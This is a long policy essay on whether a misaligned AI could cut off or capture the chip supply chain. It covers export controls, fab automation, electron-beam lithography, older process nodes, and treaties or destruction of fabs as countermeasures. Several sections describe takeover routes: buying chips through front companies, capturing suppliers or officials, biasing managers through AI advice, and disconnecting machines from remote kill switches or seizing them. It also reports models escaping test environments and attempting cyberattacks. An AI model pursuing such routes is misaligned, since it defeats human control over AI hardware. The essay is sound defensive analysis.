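Governments have used this lever in earnest only once, against China. The Dutch government has never let ASML deliver an EUV machine there. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China and barred Americans from supporting its advanced fabs. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the more advanced DUV immersion machines in September 2023 and has since extended its controls to more equipment.

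The ban on EUV machines has held, but restrictions on DUV machines came more slowly, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile them. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, then fell to 29% in 2025. By 2023, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7 nm chips with DUV machines instead of EUV by printing each of the finest layers in several passes, which takes more steps and lowers the yield. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese chipmakers are also upgrading older DUV machines through the grey market.

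Withdrawing servicing had less effect than its supporters might have hoped. In October 2022, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, within days of the new US rule. YMTC delayed its expansion but kept producing, and later replaced many foreign tools with Chinese ones. However, it didn't use EUV machines, which need more specialised care.

Smuggling has weakened the controls on finished chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. These numbers are small compared with the world's stock, so smuggling doesn't defeat controls meant to keep China behind. But even the lowest estimate would meet the minimum stock of 10,000 chips.

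Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. To limit this, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

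The forecast may be wrong, and Moonshot has an interest in how people see the controls. If the forecast is right, losing the chips would slow a capable developer by about half but not stop it. An AI cut off from new hardware would probably also improve more slowly, at least until its old chips began to fail in large numbers.

### China's own machines

Controls also give their target a reason to build what it can't buy. China has begun to produce its own DUV immersion machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

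EUV is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a laboratory in Shenzhen build a prototype that could generate EUV light. The prototype had made no chips by August 2026, according to James. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

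That month, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company says 90% of the source is Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away and names power and long-term stability as the main problems. ASML's sources had similar power in the early 2010s and didn't reach the 250 watts needed for mass production until 2017. ASML has since demonstrated 1,000 watts.

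China's attempt to replace ASML is some evidence about T, the time an AI would need to get its own chip supply going. China has been trying for years, with ample money, a large electronics industry and former ASML engineers, and it still has no usable EUV machine. An AI without any of these advantages would presumably take longer, unless it was much better at engineering or had ASML's designs. But an AI that took over existing fabs would already have about 300 EUV machines, while China had to start without any.

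A misaligned AI might have few people to help it get around the controls, while China has over a billion. Companies that lose money by refusing Chinese customers might also be far more willing to refuse an AI that threatened them. But an AI could be harder to identify than China, because it might buy chips through ordinary companies that don't appear on any list of restricted buyers.

### How an AI could capture suppliers

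An AI could deprive others of chips by controlling a single stage of the supply chain, whereas getting chips for itself would require cooperation from every stage. If it controlled ASML, for example, it could decide which fabs received machines, spare parts and engineers. ASML's customers are already waiting for machines, so some favouritism could look like ordinary scheduling.

Buying shares is the most visible way to capture a supplier. An AI would probably have to do this through people or companies acting for it. To defend ASML against hostile buyers, an independent foundation can acquire preference shares at €0.09 each, which would halve the voting power of the ordinary shares. This would help against a stranger who tried to buy a majority, but not against an investor the board already trusted.

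An AI could also get chips without controlling anyone, by signing long contracts. Chipmakers often reserve capacity years ahead for customers who commit to large orders, and a supplier that later became suspicious would have to break a contract to stop deliveries. This is the easiest route and the hardest to recognise as capture, because the AI would only be paying for what it ordered.

An AI could influence managers through the advice it gives them. ASML uses AI to plan production and diagnose faults, and in 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral. None of this suggests that anything is wrong at ASML, which lists control over what AI agents may do among its risks. But if managers came to rely on a misaligned system for forecasts and schedules, it could gradually shift their decisions without any single recommendation looking strange.

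Capturing a government might be the most powerful way for an AI to control these suppliers, because governments already have legal authority over their exports. ASML needs export licences for its EUV machines and many of its other machines, and governments decide which buyers to approve. An AI with influence over the officials who make those decisions could redirect the supply without any company breaking the law.

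### The virus at TSMC

Intrusion into factory software could stop production without anyone's agreement. On 3 August 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's fabs in Taiwan after staff installed software on a new tool and connected it to the company's network without making sure the tool was free of viruses. The virus was a variant of WannaCry, which had infected computers around the world the year before. TSMC had 80% of the affected tools running again within two days and expected the rest back the next day. It initially estimated the cost at about 3% of the quarter's revenue, or roughly $250 million.

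The virus wasn't aimed at TSMC, and a fix for the flaw it used had been available for over a year. A deliberate attack by a capable AI could be much worse. ASML also warns that malware in its products could spread to its customers, so someone who broke into one toolmaker might reach many fabs at once.

However, breaking into a fab's computers is a better way to deny chips to others than to obtain them, because stopping a fab is much easier than running one. The virus halted production by crashing computers, and TSMC's staff noticed at once. An AI that wanted chips from a fab would have to keep thousands of tools properly adjusted, and either hide its control from the staff or give them a reason to cooperate.

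### Who holds the off switch

Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do so. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that the company's fabs could not operate after an invasion because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

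If an AI seized fabs, people could use such a switch to shut them down without destroying them. But anyone with the right access could use it. An AI that broke into the system could shut down the fabs that people relied on, threaten to do so, or remove the switch before anyone used it on the AI's own machines.

If the switch stops a machine by sending it a command, an AI inside the fab might keep the machine running by disconnecting it from the network. A machine that stopped unless it received a fresh approval every week would be harder to defeat this way, because disconnecting it would also cut off its approvals. However, whoever issued the approvals could then halt every EUV machine in the world, and so could a mistake by their office or an attack on it. Requiring approval from several independent organisations would make misuse harder, but it would also give an AI more places to block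 an approval that people needed.

### What decides which way concentration cuts

A supplier can refuse to serve an AI only if it knows it is serving one, and suppliers can be badly wrong about their customers. In October 2024, analysts took apart one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found a processor made by TSMC, which US rules had barred from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made the same design for Sophgo, another Chinese company, and stopped supplying Sophgo after the match was discovered. US officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors. TSMC had lawyers, a legal duty to check and a well-known company to look out for, so it would have been even less likely to recognise an AI behind an unremarkable customer.

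Once someone noticed, the companies and governments would have to act together. The Dutch licence requirement came into force nearly a year after the US controls of October 2022, even though the two governments are allies and agreed on the target. An AI could use such a delay to stockpile, as Chinese companies did. Copies of the same AI might coordinate within minutes, though they would still have to wait for people to build and deliver their orders.

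*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends distributing essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to make it harder for anyone to seize extreme power. A second maker of EUV machines would prevent whoever captured ASML from cutting off everyone else. But it would also give an AI a second place to buy, so refusing to sell to it would work only if both companies refused. Several suppliers under shared rules for checking customers would probably be safer than one, provided that a warning from any of them could stop sales by all.

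Having only a few suppliers helps people most if they identify a misaligned AI early, while the suppliers and their governments are still independent of it. People could then cut off its supply of new hardware within months, before it had enough chips to do without more. If the AI stays hidden until it controls a key supplier or the government that licenses that supplier, the concentration helps the AI instead, and people may have no other supplier to turn to.

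## Automated fabs and simpler ways to make chips

Suppliers can cut an AI off from new chips only while it needs people to make them. The AI could end that dependence by using robots to run fabs like today's, or by making chips in a simpler way that takes fewer suppliers and less skill. Either would shorten T, the time it would need to set up its own chip supply.

### What people still do in an automated fab

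Leading fabs already automate transport, scheduling and routine adjustments. TSMC's annual report for 2024 describes a transport system that connects several very large fabs and works alongside mobile robots. Industry insiders cited in TMTPost's *三星电子半导体部门设机器人团队，拟2028年开始实际部署* say wafer processing is 90% automated and packaging and testing 80%. But even a fab that is 90% automated can stop within weeks if nobody attends to its tools.

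People maintain the tools, trace unfamiliar faults and develop new processes. A machine has no established procedure to follow when developing a new process, as Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, points out in Chen's *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO* (2026).

The largest remaining job is preventive maintenance, the regular cleaning, inspection and replacement of parts before they fail. In July and August 2025, Korean industry groups asked 79 people from chip companies, including Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, how long it would take to automate this work. About half said ten years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. The average answer was 8.23 years, which would mean late 2033.

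SEMI, the industry association that published the results, blames incompatible designs more than a lack of technology. Shim explains in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* that toolmakers didn't design their machines for robots to work on, each company records its data differently, and over 97% of the logistics for parts is unsuited to robots. SEMI develops standards, so it may be inclined to see a shortage of them, but work on these standards has barely begun. SEMI announced task forces on how maintenance robots should communicate and operate safely only in April 2026, in *New Standards Initiative Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters*. An AI that took over a fab would have the same machines, which are hard for robots to maintain.

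### Plans for fabs without people

Samsung has made the most ambitious public plans. Samsung (2026) announced in February that all its manufacturing would move to "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. The announcement covers phones and appliances as well as chips, and a factory run by AI could still employ people. Saleem, in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage*, reports that Samsung aims to make its chip fabs completely unmanned by the same year.

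Samsung's schedule for robots makes 2030 look optimistic for a fab with no people. Its chip division has set up a robotics team that plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, test their technology in 2027 and put the first robots to work in 2028, according to ETNews' *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026). The robots will probably start with preventive maintenance, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026). A 2028 start would leave about two years to automate the rest of the work.

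Results so far are mostly in software. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, the Samsung executive Yongho Song described a system of AI agents that detects a fault, diagnoses it and starts the response. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026), Song said the system had cut the time to recover production to about a third. Song also showed a video of a planned system in which a wheeled robot brings parts to a faulty tool and a humanoid robot inspects it. Kim's *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (2026) reports that Samsung intends to show its first humanoid for precision manufacturing in January 2027.

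Other companies are at a similar stage. TrendForce cites reports that SK Hynix will install 2,000 Nvidia GPUs at one of its sites to run AI agents and a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the factory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are reportedly still working out a shared way to charge mobile robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). The American toolmaker Lam Research already has a robot, Dextro, that cleans the chambers of etching tools and replaces worn parts. But a human operator controls it (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*).

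### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within about ten years and Lee in about fifty, mainly because they see robots differently.

Cotra thinks humanoid robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, so better AI could soon make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks harder but is easier for a robot, because it depends on physics that engineers understand well.

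Lee also doubts that the robots will last. A human body can work for decades, but a robot is useless to a business if its elbow motor wears out after a week. A trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina supports him on both points. The robot maker Figure reported in 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there in about 1,250 hours of running. The forearm, which is crowded with the motors and wiring for the wrist and hand, failed most often. The robots also repeated a single task, while a fab technician has to work on many kinds of tool.

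However, an AI without people could make do with worse robots than a business could. The robots would have to do more work than their own upkeep takes, but they would not have to be cheaper than human workers. If a robot ran for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair took another robot ten hours, repairs would take only a tenth of the robots' time. The AI would still need spare parts, and therefore factories to make them. Lee partly agrees, saying that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week.

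Production of humanoid robots is growing from a small base. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, and IDC estimates about 18,000. If production started at 15,000 a year and doubled annually, manufacturers would have made 10 million robots after a little over nine years and 100 million after nearly thirteen. Lee similarly expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots, but he doesn't think anyone has built that prototype yet. Cotra agrees that this is the crux, because if today's humanoids count as that prototype, the trend has already started.

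Lee's next reason is that the last 1% of tasks is hard to automate. Ten years ago, Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with cheap specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. Those people would be spread all over the world, for example at a particular mine in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many of the leftover tasks at about the same time, as language models did with programming, conversation and essay writing.

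The 1% of stops that robots can't fix matter less to an AI that needs some chips than to a company that needs a fab at full capacity. The unattended fab in the earlier example had an even chance of losing every tool of some type within 28 days. If robots could fix 99% of the stops and had the spare parts, that time would grow a hundredfold, to almost eight years. If ten of the tool types had only two tools each, it would grow from nine days to about two and a half years. Robots much less capable than a human technician could therefore keep a fab producing for years, at a declining rate.

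The two also disagree about whether anyone will pay for this. Lee asks whether a fab would run much faster without its staff. If not, automation would save only some thousands of salaries, a small sum compared with the cost of the tools. Cotra replies that fabs are in short supply, and that automation would let companies build more of them in places without enough trained people. Recent events support Cotra's view. TSMC was building 25 fabs and packaging plants in 2026, compared with five or six in a normal year, and still couldn't meet demand, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). Samsung may have another motive, since Saleem links its plans to a costly dispute with its union over bonuses.

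The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that many suppliers make obscure components whose production few people would bother to automate. The survey of chip companies is consistent with Cotra's ten-year figure for maintenance inside fabs. But self-sufficiency also requires mines, chemical plants and toolmakers to run without people, so ten years looks too short for the whole chain unless general-purpose robots improve very quickly.

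Cotra allows that very capable AI might instead invent small self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and never need millions of humanoid robots. Lee thinks this could happen but might take decades. Nobody has good evidence for or against this possibility.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. These workers have tacit knowledge, which is skill that practitioners haven't written down. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem.

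In 2023, TSMC postponed the start of production at its first modern fab in Arizona from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked enough workers skilled in installing the tools, and it brought experienced people from Taiwan to help. The fab later reached yields comparable to those in Taiwan. The knowledge was transferred within a few years, but this relied on people who already had it.

Cotra has two replies. The first is that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. The projects at Samsung and SK Hynix are a step in this direction. TrendForce cites a report that Samsung now requires toolmakers to include AI agents in newly ordered equipment, and such agents could record what engineers do when something goes wrong. Much of the knowledge is still missing from the records, since fabs log many maintenance tasks by hand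 and every company does it differently. The first reply will therefore get stronger as fabs automate, but an AI that acted today would benefit little from such training.

The second reply is that AI may become good enough at learning to work out again how to make chips from textbooks and experiments, badly at first and then better. How quickly it does so depends on how fast a fab can run experiments. If each of 1,000 steps took an hour and there were no queues, a wafer would take six weeks instead of the usual 16. That would allow eight or nine complete rounds of trial and error a year, and more than 150 in twenty years, and each round could test many variations side by side. An engineer can also test a few steps at a time without making a whole chip.

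Lee's guess of decades is close to the 20 years that an AI running a thousand copies on eight chips each would have, according to the wear-out curve. The outcome could therefore go either way if the AI learned no faster than people. But the survivors in Lee's example have human hands, and an AI with poor robots might know what to try but be unable to do it.

### Would advanced AI speed up chip-making?

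An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States argued in an online post that advanced AI would speed up chip-making only modestly. The engineer imagines AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. Such AI could plan fabs, analyse defects and train technicians faster, but concrete would still need about a month to harden and toolmakers would still wait for parts. Tuning a new process takes one to two years of real production because its steps interact in ways that nobody can yet simulate. Humanoid robots would add little, in the engineer's view, because fabs have already automated everything except maintenance and repair, and technicians are fairly quick to train.

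The engineer concludes that chip-making capacity would grow 20–30% faster over two to three years. Annual growth in advanced manufacturing capacity would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%, so after three years capacity would be only about 8–11% larger than it would have been otherwise.

The post overstates ASML's output of EUV machines. It gives about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another, but ASML sold 48 in all of 2025, an average of 12 a quarter. The quarterly figure is more than five times too high and probably includes every kind of lithography machine. The correction helps the engineer's case, since EUV machines are scarcer than the post implies.

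The 14% growth rate is a bigger weakness. TSMC is now building plants at several times its usual pace, and it expects first-year capacity for its 2 nm process to be 45% higher than it was for 3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Growth in wafers also understates growth in AI hardware. The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, partly because accelerators take a rising share of the wafers and partly because each new design gets more computing power from the same amount of silicon.

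An AI on its own needs what Cotra elsewhere calls adequacy, the ability to produce anything at all without people, however slowly. It doesn't need to speed up a growing industry. The engineer's time limits apply to an AI too. A new fab takes two to four years to build, an EUV machine seven to nine months to assemble and install, and a new process one to two years to tune. Even done one after another, these steps would take less than seven years. This assumes that toolmakers are still in business, and an AI that had to replace them as well would need longer. But physical delays of this kind don't by themselves push T beyond twenty years.

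The engineer's warning about robots is more serious for an AI working without people. A robot that mistakes one seal for a very similar one could ruin many wafers before anything detected the error, so a company would test it for months before trusting it. An AI with only one working fab could tolerate few such mistakes.

### Drawing chips with electron beams

Byrnes, who argued that an AI could run on scavenged chips, also doubts that it would have to copy today's chip industry. Companies have spent decades reducing the cost of making chips rather than simplifying the process, and an AI with plenty of time could choose methods that no company would pay for. His example is electron-beam lithography, with millions of slow machines in warehouses covering square kilometres.

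An electron-beam machine works somewhat like an old television tube. A gun emits electrons, magnetic lenses focus them into a spot a few nanometres wide, and electric or magnetic fields steer the spot over the photoresist. Switching the beam on and off draws the pattern, so the machine doesn't need a mask. Developing and etching then proceed as usual. Laboratories have drawn lines less than 10 nm wide this way, finer than the roughly 12 nm calculated earlier for an EUV machine. The main limit on resolution is how the electrons scatter in the resist and the silicon beneath it, since their wavelength is far too small to matter.

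The drawback is speed. An EUV machine exposes a whole area at once, while an electron beam has to visit every spot. The time to draw one layer is

t = D × A × f / I

where D is the electric charge the resist needs per square centimetre, A is the area of the chip, f is the fraction of it that the beam has to expose, and I is the beam current. Reasonable values for fine patterns are 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, half the area exposed, and a current of 10 nanoamperes. A processor the size of the H100's covers 8 square centimetres, so one layer takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

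An EUV machine rated at 220 wafers an hour can expose one layer on 13,200 such processors in that time. Matching that rate would take about 147,000 single-beam machines, but an AI trying to survive wouldn't have to match it. If it wanted 10,000 working processors a year, enough to replace all of the minimum stock assumed earlier, it would have to start about 22,000 at a 45% yield. If each processor has 25 fine layers and the machines run 70% of the time, about 1,000 single-beam machines would be enough.

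Machines with many beams are much faster. The Dutch company Mapper developed one with about 65,000 beams that was meant to expose roughly one wafer an hour. The table compares the three, assuming 60 processors per wafer.

| Machine | Wafers per hour, for one layer | Machines needed to match one EUV machine | Machines needed for 10,000 working processors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 220 | 1 | 1 |
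| Electron beam, about 65,000 beams | 1 | 220 | 2 |
| Electron beam, one beam | 0.0015 | 147,000 | 1,000 |

Byrnes's "millions" of machines is therefore far more than survival requires. A million single-beam machines would match the output of only about seven EUV machines, but they would still make about 10 million processors a year.

Making the memory too would roughly double the number of machines needed. The 80 gigabytes in an H100 take about 40 memory chips, which together contain more than five times as much silicon as the processor. If five of their layers were fine enough to require the electron beam, the AI would need another 1,000 machines. Halving the width of the lines would make the writing take about four times as long, because each spot needs a certain number of electrons to come out reliably.

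Byrnes says electron-beam lithography machines are vastly easier to build than EUV machines, and for single-beam machines this is clearly right. Universities run them, and laboratories often make them by converting ordinary electron microscopes, of which there are thousands. Multi-beam machines, which are faster, are much harder to build. Mapper worked on its multi-beam design for well over a decade and went bankrupt in 2018, after which ASML bought its technology. The part that switches thousands of beams on and off is itself a chip, so an AI would need a working fab, or a stock of these parts, to build multi-beam machines.

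A thousand simple machines would also mean maintaining a thousand sets of vacuum pumps and electron guns, and each beam would have to stay in position for 11 hours at a time. If 2,000 machines each stopped once a month, robots would have to handle nearly 70 stops a day, about twice as many as in the example fab with 1,000 tools.

Even if all this worked, the AI would still need most of the fab. Electron beams would replace the EUV machine, its mirrors and the masks, but the AI would still have to do all the other steps and find pure chemicals for them. Byrnes's broader point could apply to those steps too, but nobody has worked out a simple version of the whole process for advanced chips.

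Primitive chips can be made with much simpler equipment. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, a student in New Jersey, made a chip with 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. In Japan, the research institute AIST led the development of the Minimal Fab, a set of machines, each 30 centimetres wide, that process wafers half an inch across. Sealed containers protect the wafers, so the machines can stand in an ordinary room. These examples show that fabs have enormous clean rooms because they make fine chips cheaply in huge numbers. But both methods are a long way from making an accelerator, since their features are around a micrometre or larger and an H100's processor has 80 billion transistors.

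### Going back to older chips

An AI could avoid much of this difficulty by making chips at older process nodes, which need neither EUV nor electron beams. These chips would use more electricity per operation. The table gives the energy per 8-bit operation, calculated by dividing each chip's rated power by the manufacturer's stated peak speed.

| Chip | Year | Process node | Needs EUV? | Trillionths of a joule per operation |
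|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 2015 | 28 nm | No | 0.8 |
| Nvidia T4 | 2018 | 12 nm | No | 0.5 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | No | 0.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | Yes | 0.35 |

The energy penalty for making AI chips with older methods is surprisingly small. Google's first TPU used only a little over twice as much energy per operation as an H100, because its designers left out almost everything except the arithmetic that AI needs. The A100, which TSMC made with DUV machines alone, comes even closer to the H100's efficiency. An AI that lost every EUV machine but could run a 7 nm fab could still make accelerators as good as those of 2020.

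However, each older chip does less work. Matching the peak speed of one H100 would take about 21 of the first TPUs, with roughly nine times as much silicon. Memory is a bigger problem. A chip running a language model has to keep reading the model's parameters, and the first TPU read its memory about a hundred times more slowly than an H100 does. Older methods can produce HBM, but in smaller amounts. AMD's Fury X graphics card, from 2015, combined a 28 nm processor with 4 gigabytes of the first HBM. Twenty of these cards would hold as much data as one H100 but draw about 5.5 kilowatts, eight times as much power. Running them day and night would take around 80 large solar panels, plus batteries. That would ruin a company competing on price, but an AI could still run a few thousand copies of itself this way.

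Older nodes need many of the same kinds of supplier as newer ones. A 28 nm fab still uses DUV immersion machines, bare wafers, photoresist, special gases and a steady flow of spare parts, but more companies supply them. Nikon also makes immersion machines, and China has begun to. At about 90 nm and above, simpler DUV machines without immersion are enough, and Canon makes those too. Some of the tools are also very durable, such as ASML's machines from the 1990s.

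An older process also tolerates more errors because it has fewer steps. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining a chip, a process with 400 steps gives a yield of 67%, compared with 37% for one with 1,000. An older fab can also tolerate dirtier air and clumsier repairs, because its patterns are coarse enough to be unaffected by some particles that would ruin a finer one. But chips made at 90 nm would probably use about six times as much energy per operation as those made at 28 nm, since their transistors are larger and run at a higher voltage.

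An AI with capable robots would therefore probably do best to restart an older fab whose tools had survived, then use the chips from that fab while it learned harder processes. If the restart took ten years, the AI would still have 15 million of the original 40 million H100e, based on the wear-out curve. But without robots that can replace a pump or a seal, it could not run even a fab from the 1990s.

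## Shutting down or destroying fabs as a last resort

Until an AI can run a fab without people, people can end its supply of new chips by closing the fabs, even if they don't know which customers are working for it. They could agree to halt production, withdraw supplies and service, disable the machines, or destroy the plants. The table compares these options using rough estimates.

| Act | How soon fabs stop | How easily people can undo it | Who could order it | Harm to everyone else |
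|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | After months or years of negotiation | Fabs restart within weeks if staff and tools are ready | Governments acting together | Fairly small, if it covers only AI chips |
| Withdrawal of supplies and service | Weeks to months | Supplies resume quickly, but neglected tools take longer | Suppliers, or the governments that license them | Every customer of the affected fabs loses chips |
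| Disabling machines | Minutes to hours | Hours to weeks, if the machines are undamaged | Whoever has access to the controls | The same, plus the risk that someone misuses the controls |
| Physical destruction | At once | Years | The government on whose land the fab stands, or an attacker | Severe, with possible deaths and war |

Disabling machines looks like the best choice because it is fast and reversible. But it requires a switch like the one ASML and TSMC reportedly have for TSMC's EUV machines, and an AI could take control of that switch.

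Withdrawing supplies doesn't always need every government's consent, because the United States claims authority over foreign equipment that contains American technology. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would give allies, particularly Japan and the Netherlands, 150 days to show progress in tightening their controls on chip-making equipment. After that, the US Commerce Department would impose its own controls. The bill is aimed at China, and 150 days would be far too long in an emergency.

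### Treaties that could halt production

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written the most detailed plans for an agreed halt. Its researchers expect superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs, restrict AI research and track AI chips. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, not to fight one that already exists.

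The draft would let fabs stay open by default, under monitoring. Inspectors would monitor the plants that make AI processors and HBM, and track the finished chips to a declared data centre. Where monitoring isn't feasible, "production of AI chips will be halted" until it is. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says more bluntly that the plants would accept monitoring "or else shut down". The coalition could also cap annual production at a level that would replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. Scher and colleagues considered banning all new AI chips in case monitoring proved impossible, but preferred to let production continue because the chips would be useful for permitted work.

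A halt could be limited fairly narrowly to AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips in 2025 came from versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have much more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Fabs could therefore keep making other chips, which would also keep their staff in practice and their tools in working order.

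The draft would normally let members sell chips to one another, but selling chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule for equipment on the grounds that AI chips are typically used for only a few years, while a fab can supply a country for much longer. But chips can keep working after that, so a country that stockpiled them and then left the treaty could use them for longer than the draft assumes.

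Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but probably couldn't join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes itself as illustrative and notes that its drafters aren't policymakers.

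Interest in slowing AI development rose sharply in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks (Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). President Trump rejected the idea within days, saying that America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed it conceded that a limit the two countries could verify might not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). A week later, US Senator Sanders (2026) urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but didn't mention chip production.

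Goldstein and Salib argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. In that case, threatening to withdraw supplies would be a way to reach an agreed halt rather than an alternative to one.

### The "Broken Nest" debate

The best-known proposal to destroy fabs is meant to deter an invasion of Taiwan and does not concern AI. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, argued that China might no longer believe the United States would fight for Taiwan and win. It proposed that Taiwan and the United States plan "a targeted scorched-earth strategy" to make the island "unwantable", most effectively by "threatening to destroy facilities belonging to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company". If they carried out the threat, China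 would lose its most important chip supplier in the middle of a war.

McKinney and Harris hoped Taiwan would never have to carry out the threat, but China had to believe it. They therefore suggested an "automatic mechanism" that would go off once an invasion was confirmed, along with plans to evacuate the engineers. As a precedent, they cited Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron mines to deter Nazi Germany. They acknowledged that the plan would come at "great economic cost" and that the Taiwanese would have "grave concerns".

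Many people objected to the idea of destroying TSMC's fabs. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that nobody needed to destroy TSMC, because it could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment and parts. In 2023, after an American congressman mentioned the idea of blowing up the fabs, Taiwan's defence minister said that its armed forces would not tolerate it. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would help China, because Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips, and recommends a chip embargo instead.

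American officials have been less consistent. According to Yam News, a Taiwanese news site, former White House national security adviser Robert O'Brien said that the United States and its allies would never let the fabs fall into Chinese hands. After the media took this as a plan to bomb TSMC, O'Brien clarified three times that only China would destroy it. Elbridge Colby, then a former Pentagon official, repeatedly argued for disabling or destroying TSMC if China invaded. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, expected that a war would destroy the company regardless of anyone's plans.

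Chen's argument also applies to AI. If a fab would stop within weeks of losing its supplies and service, destroying it only stops production weeks sooner and makes it harder to restart. That could help if the AI were about to obtain its own supplies or robots able to run the fab. Otherwise, people would lose the fab for very little benefit.

An automatic mechanism would also work much worse against an AI than against an army, because an AI takeover may go unnoticed, whereas an invasion of Taiwan is easy to recognise. An AI could gain control of the mechanism too, as it could with the switch for EUV machines.

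### What "Superintelligence Strategy" would target

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to dominate others with AI, or risks losing control of an AI system, can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack first.

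The main targets are AI projects and their data centres, not fabs. The paper's ladder of escalation starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage of training runs, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Physical attacks on the same targets come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary, and wider hostilities come last. The paper mentions fabs as a target only once, in a list of things that insiders might secretly tamper with. It also urges countries to build more fabs on their own territory, because the West would lose its supply of AI chips if China invaded Taiwan.

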